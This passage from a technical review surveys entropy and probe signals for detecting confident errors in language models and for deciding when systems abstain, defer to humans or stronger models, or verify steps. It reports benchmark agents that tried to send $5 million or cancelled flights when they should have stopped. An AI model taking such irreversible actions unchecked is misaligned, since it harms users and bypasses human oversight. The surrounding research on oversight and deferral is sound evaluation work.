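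Kossen and colleagues also compared these probes with probes trained to predict whether an answer is correct. The two kinds performed similarly on the tasks they were trained on. On new tasks, the entropy probes' AUROC was 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model, but still below that of semantic entropy computed from samples. Even a perfect entropy probe would share semantic entropy's weakness, because its training puts confident errors in the same "low" class as confident correct answers.

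### Right and wrong answers at zero entropy

Phillips and colleagues tested how much this weakness matters for abstention. They ran four instruction-following models, each with three to eight billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options). For each model and dataset, they trained probes on 700 questions, chose thresholds on 150 and tested on the remaining 150. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC for semantic entropy, then for a probe trained on correctness, then for the two combined.

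| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 / 0.813 / 0.863 | 0.737 / 0.669 / 0.702 | 0.688 / 0.642 / 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 / 0.888 / 0.910 | 0.717 / 0.709 / 0.722 | 0.648 / 0.671 / 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 / 0.752 / 0.785 | 0.777 / 0.746 / 0.761 | 0.701 / 0.755 / 0.789 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 / 0.750 / 0.796 | 0.811 / 0.759 / 0.791 | 0.772 / 0.569 / 0.628 |

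Semantic entropy ranks errors fairly well on TriviaQA. But for Qwen, semantic entropy was almost exactly zero on a large share of the questions, including some it answered correctly and some it answered incorrectly. As described earlier, training can make all of a model's samples share one meaning on many questions.

Ties are especially common because the study counted the answers in each group instead of using their probabilities. Ten samples can divide into groups in only 42 ways, so the score has at most 42 values. The lowest above zero is 0.33 nats, for a split of nine to one, and every threshold between zero and 0.33 gives the same decisions. The score can also be zero when the model could give other answers. If a wrong answer has 90% of the probability, all ten samples will repeat it 35% of the time. More samples would expose such cases, but not those where the model virtually always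 gives the same wrong answer.

Suppose $q(s)$ is the share of wrong answers among questions with score $s$. If a rule looks only at the score, its selective risk is a weighted average of these shares,

$$R = \sum_s w_s\,q(s) \ge \min_s q(s),$$

where $w_s$ is the share of answered questions that have score $s$. No threshold can separate questions with the same score. Answering a random half of them would halve the number of errors but leave the error rate unchanged, and rescaling or recalibrating the score would leave the ties in place.

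When the target is below this floor, the system will either refuse everything or miss the target. In the invented example, suppose the true error rate at zero entropy is 10% and the target is 5%. By chance, about 9% of calibration sets would contain four or fewer errors among the 80 questions at zero entropy. In those cases, the developer would believe the system met the target, but the deployed system would make twice as many errors as intended.

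Phillips and colleagues found that, for Ministral on BioASQ, scores based on entropy alone could not bring selective risk down to 15% unless the model refused nearly every question. When they tuned thresholds to strict error targets, the error rates on test questions remained well above those targets.

### Adding a probe trained on correctness

Their remedy combines entropy with the correctness probe. This probe also takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt as input, but it is trained on whether the model's answer was right. It therefore gives different scores to questions that tie at zero entropy, and often assigns a higher risk to those the model answered wrongly. A second logistic regression merges entropy and the probe's score into one score.

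The probe improved the score that takes the least compute, the average negative log-probability of a single answer. On TriviaQA, its mean AUROC across models rose from 0.65 to 0.81. As the table shows, adding the probe to semantic entropy beat semantic entropy alone on all three sets for Qwen and on two for Gemma, but on none for Llama or Ministral.

A more direct test is whether the system meets its target error rate. Phillips and colleagues set targets from 5% to 30% and averaged the absolute difference between each target and the actual error rate on test questions. On TriviaQA, adding the probe to semantic entropy reduced this average difference from 8.4 to 5.3 percentage points, mostly because Gemma improved a lot. The difference grew from 10.9 to 15.6 points on BioASQ and from 41.1 to 49.4 on MedicalQA. They present MedicalQA as the clearest exception to a general improvement, but their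 detailed results show that BioASQ also got worse on average.

A system that refuses every question is useless but gives no wrong answers, yet the measure assigns it the model's overall error rate. That rate is high on MedicalQA, where the models answered only 17% to 23% of questions correctly. Gemma's miss of 65.7 points there is about what total refusal would produce, so it may not reflect wrong answers.

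These results are also noisy because the test sets have only 150 questions, especially at strict targets, where a system may answer only a few dozen. The researchers also trained and tested each probe on the same question set. Farquhar and colleagues found that classifiers trained on correctness did worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions, as did Kossen and colleagues, so the benefit may shrink when users ask something new.

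Probes have a clearer advantage on questions about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports AUROCs on TruthfulQA of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. Wrong answers on this benchmark had only slightly higher semantic entropy than right ones.

### Confident errors on facts the model knows

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They say a model "knows" the correct answer if it gives exactly that answer in all six attempts, one choosing the most likely token at each step and five sampled at temperature 0.5. This definition covers only whether the model answers reliably under one prompt format. It deliberately excludes misconceptions, where the model would repeat the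 wrong answer.

The researchers then put different introductions before the same questions. One resembled a child's request for help with a school project, and another told a story, with spelling mistakes, about two students taking a test. They kept the questions that the model now got wrong and measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers with the fewest mistakes. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers fell on the confident side of the threshold.

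A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used more ordinary prompts, including plain requests for accurate answers. For example, Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when prompted for truthful and accurate responses. Across six models and the same three measures, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions were confident.

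*HACK* also tested whether the distinction between known and unknown answers was real. During generation, the researchers shifted the models' hidden states toward the average for correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the models knew, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions they had never answered correctly. The difference suggests that the six-attempt test detects usable knowledge, though most errors remained in both groups.

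These percentages are shares of a small group of errors. With ordinary prompts, the models missed about 4% to 11% of the questions they knew, so confident errors affected roughly 0.3% to 5% of known questions. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but also block more correct answers. Some errors may come from having fewer worked examples rather than from the new wording, because the altered prompts included one and the knowledge test had three.

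However, chance alone can't explain the confident errors, because in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* the same questions tended to produce them under both introductions. When the researchers measured certainty by token probability, Mistral-7B's two sets of confident errors on TriviaQA overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size.

Instruction tuning made some of these errors harder to detect, though the effect depends on the measure. For Mistral-7B in *HACK*, the share of confident errors rose from 11% to 23% on TriviaQA and from 20% to 31% on Natural Questions when confidence was measured by semantic entropy. When it was measured by token probability, the share rose from 18% to 22% on TriviaQA but fell from 40% to 29% on Natural Questions.

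Abstention based on certainty did much worse on the confident errors than on errors in general, partly because the test selects errors for their high certainty. Probes did better, and adding confident errors to their training data helped further. The resulting probe beat existing methods by 1% to 5%, which still let many confident errors through.

### Errors that repeat across samples

Reasoning before answering can make wrong answers more consistent. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same Qwen3 weights with reasoning mode on and off. Each model answered every problem eight times. Two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, which covered five benchmarks and two model sizes. On MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the 8B model and from 30% to 49%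 for the 32B model.

Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. So there are fewer errors to catch, but sampling is less likely to reveal those that remain. Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on errors that appeared in every sample and 0.88 on errors that varied between samples.

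A threshold tuned with reasoning off may also be wrong with reasoning on, and vice versa. For the 8B model, a higher log-probability for the answer predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off but an incorrect one when it was on.

### Other signals for breaking ties

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, report that in some datasets the answers were wrong for nearly half of the questions on which all samples agreed. Their score uses the raw logits of the sampled tokens instead of their probabilities. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so two tokens with logits of 20 and 18 get the same probabilities as two with logits of 10 and 8. They reason that logits tend to be higher on subjects that the training data covered well. On questions where all samples agreed, their score had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.50 for semantic entropy. The gain is modest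 and may not carry over to other models, because the usual training loss does not depend on the overall level of the logits.

A newer method replaces the threshold with a comparison between several versions of a model. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) fine-tunes several small sets of additional weights for one model and records the lowest and highest probability that the resulting versions give each answer. The system commits to an answer only if its lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every alternative. For example, it answers "Paris" if the lowest probability for "Paris" is 0.6 and the highest for "Lyon" is 0.3, but returns both if those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5.

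On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to one answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. On open questions, it beat semantic entropy and another fine-tuning method by up to 19 percentage points at the same coverage. Disagreement between versions can expose an error that one version would repeat in every sample. But all the versions share the original model's weights, and the system will commit to a misconception if they all reproduce it.

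A separately trained model may have different misconceptions. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, this measure predicted errors better than the first model's own entropy for 12 of 15 pairs of models.

But different models can make the same confident mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The excess was statistically clear for two of the three Claude models. On average, both models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

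## Handing decisions to a human or a stronger model

When a system abstains, the question stays unanswered. If someone still has to decide, for example whether to remove a post or treat a patient, the system can pass the case to a person or a stronger model. Researchers call this deferral or escalation. Entropy can help choose which cases to pass on, but the right number depends on how much harm errors cause and how much time and money reviews take. The benefit depends on whether the reviewer corrects the system's errors.

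### When a review is worth its cost

Let $e$ be the probability that a decision is wrong, $C_e$ the cost of an error and $C_r$ the cost of a review. If reviewers correct every error they see, deferring costs $C_r$, and acting costs $e\,C_e$ on average. The system should therefore defer when

$$e\,C_e > C_r, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad e > \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, write the same rule in terms of the chance of being right, with a threshold of $1 - C_r/C_e$. They prove that this threshold has a lower expected cost than any other when the probabilities are accurate.

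In an invented example with perfect reviewers, a system makes 1,000 decisions, 80 of them wrong. An error costs $100 and a review costs $5, so a review is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 5%.

| Policy | Reviews | Errors caught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 80 | 5,000 |
| Review the 200 cases with the highest entropy | 200 | 60 | 3,000 |
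| The same, after entropy collapse | 200 | 30 | 6,000 |

Before the collapse, the 800 unreviewed cases contain 20 errors, a rate of 2.5%, so leaving them unreviewed makes sense. Afterward they contain 50, a rate of 6.25%, and reviewing everything would cost less. Selecting cases by entropy still catches more errors than selecting at random, since a random 200 cases would include about 16. But reviewers handle 200 cases both before and after the collapse, so a manager who tracks only their workload would not notice that the system's costs had doubled.

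Because entropy is not a probability of error, developers who want to use it in this rule first have to collect cases with known outcomes and fit a curve that converts entropy $H$ into a probability. A common choice is logistic regression:

$$P(\text{error} \mid H) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wH + b)}}.$$

If the fitted values were $w = 4$ and $b = -4$, an entropy of 0.25 nats would mean a 4.7% chance of error, and 0.5 nats would mean a 12% chance. With the costs above, the system would defer whenever entropy exceeded 0.26 nats. The curve holds only for the model and the kind of cases used to fit it, so developers need to refit it after further training. It also gives answers with the same entropy the same probability of error, so if 10% of those with zero entropy are wrong, the rule sends all of them to review.

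### Entropy thresholds in content moderation

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested deferral on moderation decisions about hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. The language model answered with a single digit, and the researchers computed entropy over its five most likely tokens. They compared an entropy threshold with a "meta-model", a small classifier trained to predict whether each decision was correct. The meta-model combined entropy with the language model's stated confidence, other measures of token probability, and two labels for cases that were inconclusive because of missing evidence or an unclear policy.

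The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on 900 decisions, 150 of them wrong. The numbers of errors caught are calculated from the paper's accuracy scores. Costs are given as multiples of the cost of one error and assume that reviewers make no mistakes. Bachar and colleagues put the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error. The last column instead uses the 5% from the invented example.

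| Policy | Reviews | Errors caught | Cost if a review costs 64% of an error | Cost if it costs 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Entropy threshold | 339 | 117 | 250 | 50 |
| Meta-model | 148 | 105 | 140 | 52 |
| Review everything | 900 | 150 | 576 | 45 |

Expensive reviews save more than they cost only if more than 64% of the flagged decisions are wrong. Of the decisions the meta-model flagged, 71% were wrong, compared with only 35% of those the entropy threshold flagged, so using the entropy threshold cost more than having no review. When reviews are cheap, the two methods cost about the same, and reviewing every decision costs least.

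The paper reports a much larger advantage for the meta-model, with a cost of $38 compared with $138 for entropy and $127 for no review. But its formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, because it correctly leaves out the cost of the error and then subtracts that cost as well.

A poorly chosen threshold can make a signal look worse than it is, even when the signal ranks errors well. For GPT-4o, entropy and the meta-model ranked errors about equally well (AUROCs of 0.905 and 0.906), but the entropy threshold led to 275 reviews and the meta-model to 151, because they balanced workload against missed errors differently. Bachar and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning made the models more confident and less well calibrated, so they left it out of their reported results.

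### Models' own escalation thresholds

A developer can also ask the model whether to act or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this with eight models, using records of hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. Each model first predicted the outcome, then saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The prompt also contained a hint whose accuracy was known, such as a statement that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers varied that accuracy to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

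Related models had very different thresholds. The threshold was 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B escalated so often that their fitted thresholds were above 100%. With the costs in the invented example, the right threshold would be 95%. A model with a threshold of 56% would usually act despite a 40% chance of error, at an expected cost of 40, to avoid a review that costs 5.

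The researchers also removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate was too high in 66% of model-condition combinations. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions they ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

Models made better choices when the prompt stated that a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, especially when they also reasoned at length. With that ratio, a model should act only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often each model chose the option with the lower expected loss.

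| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples of reading the accuracy from the hint and calculating the expected cost of acting. The model chose correctly at least 98% of the time on every dataset, including the film preferences, which were not in its training data. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and only 48% to 68% of its choices were correct at the four-to-one cost ratio. Fine-tuning had taught the model to apply the cost rule but not to estimate its own chance of error. Entropy might supply that estimate once converted to a probability, but the study did not measure entropy.

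### Escalating while the model works

A system can save computation by deferring before the answer is complete. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proposes Bayesian self-escalation, in which a small model starts a task and hands it to a stronger one if success looks unlikely. The system maintains an estimate $B_t$ of the chance that the final answer will be right and updates it after every token. From labeled runs, it learns how common each entropy value $h$ is in runs that succeed, $f_1(h)$, and in runs that fail, $f_0(h)$. Each new value then changes the odds of success:

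$$\frac{B_t}{1-B_t} = \frac{B_{t-1}}{1-B_{t-1}} \cdot \frac{f_1(h_t)}{f_0(h_t)}.$$

Suppose the small model solves 60% of tasks, so the odds of success start at 1.5 to 1. An entropy value that is twice as common in failures halves the odds and lowers the estimated chance of success to 43%. Another such value lowers it to 27%, and a value twice as common in successes then raises it back to 43%. With a plain entropy threshold, the system would hand over the task at the first value above the cutoff, regardless of earlier values.

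The stronger model may also be wrong. Let $q$ be its chance of being right, $\gamma$ the cost of handing over, $L$ the cost of a wrong answer, and $\kappa$ the cost of each of the $T-t$ tokens the small model has left to write. Handing over is cheaper than finishing when

$$B_t < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\,\kappa}{L}.$$

With a perfect reviewer and no tokens left, this formula becomes the cost rule above. But it doesn't account for the information the next few tokens might provide. In Shaikh's simulation, it set a threshold of 83% at the first token, and the system handed over 62% of tasks at that point. A better schedule, calculated backward from the last token, kept the threshold between 2% and 8% until the end and then raised it to 75%.

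Using nearly the same amount of compute, the better schedule reached 96.0% accuracy and a plain entropy threshold reached 91.0%. Most of that gap came from the budget chosen for the comparison. When Shaikh tuned each type of rule to minimize total cost, a Bayesian rule reached 96.0% and the plain threshold 95.6%.

The simulation also shows that the method can miss confident errors. When Shaikh gave 30% of the failing runs the entropy pattern of successful ones, the share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37%, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%.

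In a test with real models, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model could hand any of 257 programming tasks to a 7-billion-parameter version. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. The estimate of success combined running averages of entropy and two other measures of token probability. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of a response to 0.76 at the end. Entropy at single steps was less dependable. It was higher in failing runs from early on, but the difference disappeared and briefly reversed roughly 25% to 55% of the way through.

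With a threshold of 50%, the system handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through the response. It solved 74.7% of the tasks, compared with about 69% if it had handed over a random 37%. Waiting for complete answers before choosing which tasks to hand over used 43% more tokens and was about as accurate.

Shaikh reports that the method used no more computation than the small model alone, but this comparison counts tokens from the large and small models equally. Neither model solved 43 of the tasks, so the method could not have solved more than 83.3%, whichever tasks it handed over. The evidence that Bayesian updating beats a plain entropy threshold comes only from simulation, because the real test did not include such a threshold.

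Deferral also needs a reviewer who can reach a different decision. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026), a model decided which medical papers belonged in a review. Its first response sounded unsure for 22% of papers on average. In those cases, it received more information and decided again, but it never changed its decision.

### Agents that ask for help between steps

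An agent that acts in steps can ask for help before any step. KnowNo, a robot planner that Allen Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early example. Its language model rated several possible next actions, and the planner kept every action whose probability exceeded a cutoff. The researchers set this cutoff using conformal prediction on labeled cases. If more than one action remained, the robot asked a person. For example, a request for "the bowl" could leave two actions if there were two bowls on the counter.

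In *ExpSeek* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents that answer questions by searching the web get advice from another language model when the average token entropy of a step is high. To set the cutoff, the researchers had a model label the steps in trial runs as correct or mistaken. They then fitted a logistic curve and chose the entropy at which the chance of a mistake is 50%. Under the cost rule, that cutoff is right only if a mistake is twice as bad as asking for advice.

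Refitting the curve on resampled data gave a range for the entropy cutoff. The agent gets no advice when entropy is below the range and always gets advice when it is above. Within the range, the chance of advice rises from 0 to 1. For intermediate steps, the range was 0.31 to 0.41 for Qwen3-8B and 0.88 to 1.38 for Qwen3-32B. An entropy of 0.6 would always trigger advice for the smaller model and never for the larger one.

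Entropy predicted mistakes only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.62 for intermediate steps and 0.72 for final answers. Intermediate steps are harder to judge because an agent exploring several reasonable routes also has high entropy.

The advice raised average accuracy across four benchmarks from 32.2% to 41.5% for the 8B agent and from 37.8% to 45.3% for the 32B agent. Much of this gain may come from the advice itself rather than its timing. The table shows results for the 8B agent on two of the benchmarks. "Frequent advice" means advice from the first step onward, with a one-step pause after each intervention.

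| When the agent gets advice | GAIA accuracy | GAIA time per question | xbench accuracy | xbench time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 29.1% | 67 s | 25.6% | 51 s |
| Frequent advice | 38.8% | 330 s | 36.4% | 300 s |
| When entropy is high | 36.9% | 128 s | 37.2% | 144 s |

The entropy trigger saved time, but the table doesn't show whether advice came at the right steps. That would require a comparison with advice given equally often at random steps. Advice also raised the entropy of intermediate steps, so a cutoff fitted to runs without advice may trigger too often once the agent starts receiving advice.

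### Reasons to stop that entropy may miss

An agent can be certain of its next step and still have good reason not to take it. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent can proceed with one task, but the other contains a single change that should make it refuse or ask a question. The agent scores only if it handles both correctly.

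Of the models available in spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%) scored highest. Gemini more often completed the tasks that could go ahead, while Claude more often stopped when it should. Across all models, agents completed 80.6% of the tasks that could go ahead but stopped correctly on only 59.1% of the tasks where they should have stopped.

The table lists the eight reasons to stop and the 17 models' average score on each. The study did not measure entropy, so the last column is a judgment based on what entropy measures.

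| Reason to stop | Average score | Could entropy register it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | 51% | Yes, if the model wavers between values |
| Ambiguous action | 39% | Yes, if the model wavers between readings |
| Conflicting instructions | 33% | Not if the model follows one and ignores the other |
| Conflicting evidence | 28% | Not if the model accepts one source and ignores the other |
| Insufficient tools | 67% | Unreliably; checking the list of tools is more direct |
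| Tool failure | 56% | Unreliably; checking for error messages is more direct |
| High-stakes action | 36% | No |
| Risk discovered during the task | 55% | No |

Averaging entropy over a step can hide a missing parameter. Suppose a user asks for a flight without giving a date, and the model assigns equal probability to three dates. The entropy at the date is 1.10 nats, but in a step of 200 tokens it adds less than 0.006 to the average. If the model has already written that it will assume Friday, the entropy at the date is close to zero. Sampling the whole step several times and comparing the dates would be more likely to reveal the gap. The user can then supply the date, so the system doesn't need an expert reviewer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes agents that ask a clarifying question only when the reply should reduce uncertainty about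 what the user wants.

High stakes make an error more harmful but no more likely. If a mistaken transfer would cost $5 million and a review costs $5, the review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above one in a million, and no entropy measurement can show that the chance is lower than that. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, three models tried to send $5 million when they should have stopped, and only the low balance of the simulated account prevented the transfers. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) recommends prioritizing reviews in general by the chance of error, the impact of the error, the cost of the review and whether the reviewer can do anything about the problem.

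An agent also has to stop before it does something it can't undo. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information. Agents were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only required a report. A check on the final answer comes too late for a canceled flight, so the system has to run the check before each irreversible action.

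### How people handle deferred cases

Real reviewers miss some errors. In the invented example, if they correct only 70% of the wrong decisions they see, reviewing the 200 highest-entropy cases costs 4,800 instead of 3,000, and reviewing every case costs 7,400 instead of 5,000.

Simulations of deferral usually assume that people decide deferred cases as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Each clinician read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for three possible causes. They worked without AI on the first three cases. On the other six, some clinicians saw all of an AI model's predictions. For the other clinicians, the system withheld the wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and showed a message that the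 model "defers to you". The table covers only the diagnoses for which the system would withhold the prediction.

| Condition | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their usual level, but clinicians still missed more of the needed ones than usual. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had. Fatigue may also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first.

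The system in this experiment used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. A system that relied on entropy would still show its confident errors, and clinicians who saw wrong predictions did worst.

Showing reviewers the model's answer to a deferred case can mislead them too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people reviewed 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but where it was wrong the gain was 5.3 points and statistically unclear. When people saw the model's outputs directly, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people rely on AI less when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation.

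*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) warns that unnecessary deferrals can delay care and add to clinicians' work. In the moderation test with GPT-4o-mini, reviewers would have had to read 222 correct decisions to catch 117 errors under the entropy threshold, but only 43 to catch 105 under the meta-model. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) hypothesizes that a one-sided stream of cases can also make reviewers careless. For example, an airport screener who receives only harmless pointed objects may start to dismiss all pointed objects quickly.

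People can also trust the unflagged cases too much. *Trusting the Tool* describes errors of omission, in which people miss problems that an automated aid did not flag. Confident errors are especially likely to be missed this way. The clinicians worked from written cases and the moderation results come from benchmark data, so neither study shows how often this happens in a working hospital or moderation team. An organization can estimate its own rate by reviewing a random sample of unflagged decisions. In the invented example, a sample of 100 would contain two or three errors on average before the entropy collapse and about six afterward.

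## Using entropy to decide what to verify

A reviewer can sometimes catch mistakes without redoing all of a model's work, by rerunning one calculation, testing one edit to a program or having a second model check whether one step follows from the last. But each check takes time or computation, so checking everything is impractical when a system writes thousands of answers with dozens of steps each. Entropy is an appealing way to choose what to check because the model already computes the necessary probabilities. It helps somewhat in selecting answers, but it is less useful for finding the faulty step within an answer, and it doesn't measure how much damage a faulty step would do.

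### Spending a limited budget

The basic algorithm gives every step a risk score and checks steps from the highest score down until the budget runs out. With $n$ steps and a budget of $k$ checks, a random selection includes a fraction $k/n$ of the errors on average. Ranking is better whenever the top $k$ steps contain more than that fraction. For example, if 100 steps include five errors and the budget allows ten checks, ten random steps contain 0.5 errors on average, so a score that places two errors in its top ten does four times as well.

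This comparison treats all checks as equally useful and harmless. A fuller estimate of the value of checking step $i$ is

$$v_i = L_i\left[e_i\,d - (1-e_i)\,f\right] - c,$$

where $e_i$ is the chance that the step is wrong, $L_i$ the loss if it stays wrong, $d$ the chance that a check repairs an error, $f$ the chance that it spoils a correct step, and $c$ the cost of the check. If checks cost the same, the system should start with the highest $v_i$ and stop when $v_i$ reaches zero. Entropy bears mainly on $e_i$.

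The chance of spoiling a correct answer can be large. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026), the small model Qwen3-4B checked and revised all its answers to CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and its accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.3%. The checks turned 5.9% of all answers from right to wrong, so they can have corrected only about 1.8%. At those rates, even a check that took no extra compute would be worthwhile only for an answer that is more likely wrong than right.

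### Entropy within a solution

Entropy varies widely between tokens in a chain of reasoning. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected more than a million tokens from Qwen3-8B's solutions to competition mathematics problems, sampled at temperature 1. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% had more than 0.672. The lowest-entropy tokens tended to finish a word, a piece of code or a mathematical expression. The highest-entropy tokens were often connecting words such as "however", "since", "suppose" and "wait", which open a new part of the argument. Wang and colleagues call these forking tokens because the reasoning can branch there.

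Researchers tested whether forks, the tokens with entropy above 0.672 nats, matter by setting their temperature separately from that of the other tokens. Lowering the temperature at forks hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at forks worked much better than raising it elsewhere, where it could produce nonsense. High entropy at a fork can therefore be useful variety, and a system that treats every fork as a suspected error will check many places where the model had several good ways to continue.

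Averaging entropy over a step doesn't remove this problem. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total, while a few transition words contributed most of it. A step's average entropy therefore depends partly on how many transition words it contains. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus in earlier work on whether entropy peaks mark real forks or a model's uncertainty.

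The pattern seems to persist through some reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with DAPO and found that about 87% of the positions in the top 20% by entropy were the same before and after training. Ranking positions within each response may therefore keep working after training has made a fixed entropy threshold obsolete. But DAPO's looser upper clipping bound helps keep entropy up, so this result doesn't show what happens to the ranking after entropy collapses.

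### Finding the faulty step

A reviewer who checks the highest-entropy words first can end up looking at a harmless word before an error. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model tracked soccer players as they swapped positions. The model wrote that Claire was now "left midfielder" when the correct answer was "right midfielder". It had given "left" a probability of 0.773 and "right" 0.222, so the entropy was about 0.6 nats. Later it began a sentence with "At", which had a probability of 0.252, against 0.222 for "After" and 0.173 for "Now". The entropy there was at least 1.35 nats, although all three words led to the same conclusion.

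They then tested entropy on 300 flawed responses from each of two datasets, one of math problems and one of logic puzzles, for three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They treated each sentence as a step and scored it by the entropy of its most uncertain token. The 10% of steps with the highest scores included the first wrong step in 13% to 25% of responses, compared with about 10% if the steps were chosen at random. On harder science questions with newer models, the figures were 18% for gpt-oss-20b and 28% for Qwen3.5-27B.

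Their own score did better. It measures how far the probability of each written token falls when the numbers representing the preceding text are slightly disturbed. In the soccer example, the probability of "left" was sensitive to such disturbances, but that of "At" was not. The better of two versions put the first wrong step in the top 10% in only 34% to 45% of the mathematics and logic responses, and it requires access to the model's internals.

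A sudden change in entropy is no better at showing where a solution first goes wrong. *InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much average entropy dropped from each step to the next in solutions where people had marked the first wrong step. Across five models, the drop distinguished correct steps from first errors with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Whole solutions were easier to tell apart. On average, entropy ended lower in correct solutions than in incorrect ones for every model and dataset, though the difference was clearer in some cases than in others.

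Entropy may work better for comparing token positions that serve the same function. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) examines the points in long multi-step tasks where certain errors typically occur, and finds that mistaken predictions there are more uncertain than correct ones. This comparison excludes the connecting words that distort an entropy ranking of all tokens.

One sensible way to use a weak signal of where errors occur is to narrow the search with it, then identify the error by another method. *MedEvo* (2026), which trains a model on medical questions, uses entropy only to propose which part of a wrong solution to audit. A separate auditor then reads the question, image and reasoning to find where the error begins.

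### Systems that act on uncertainty

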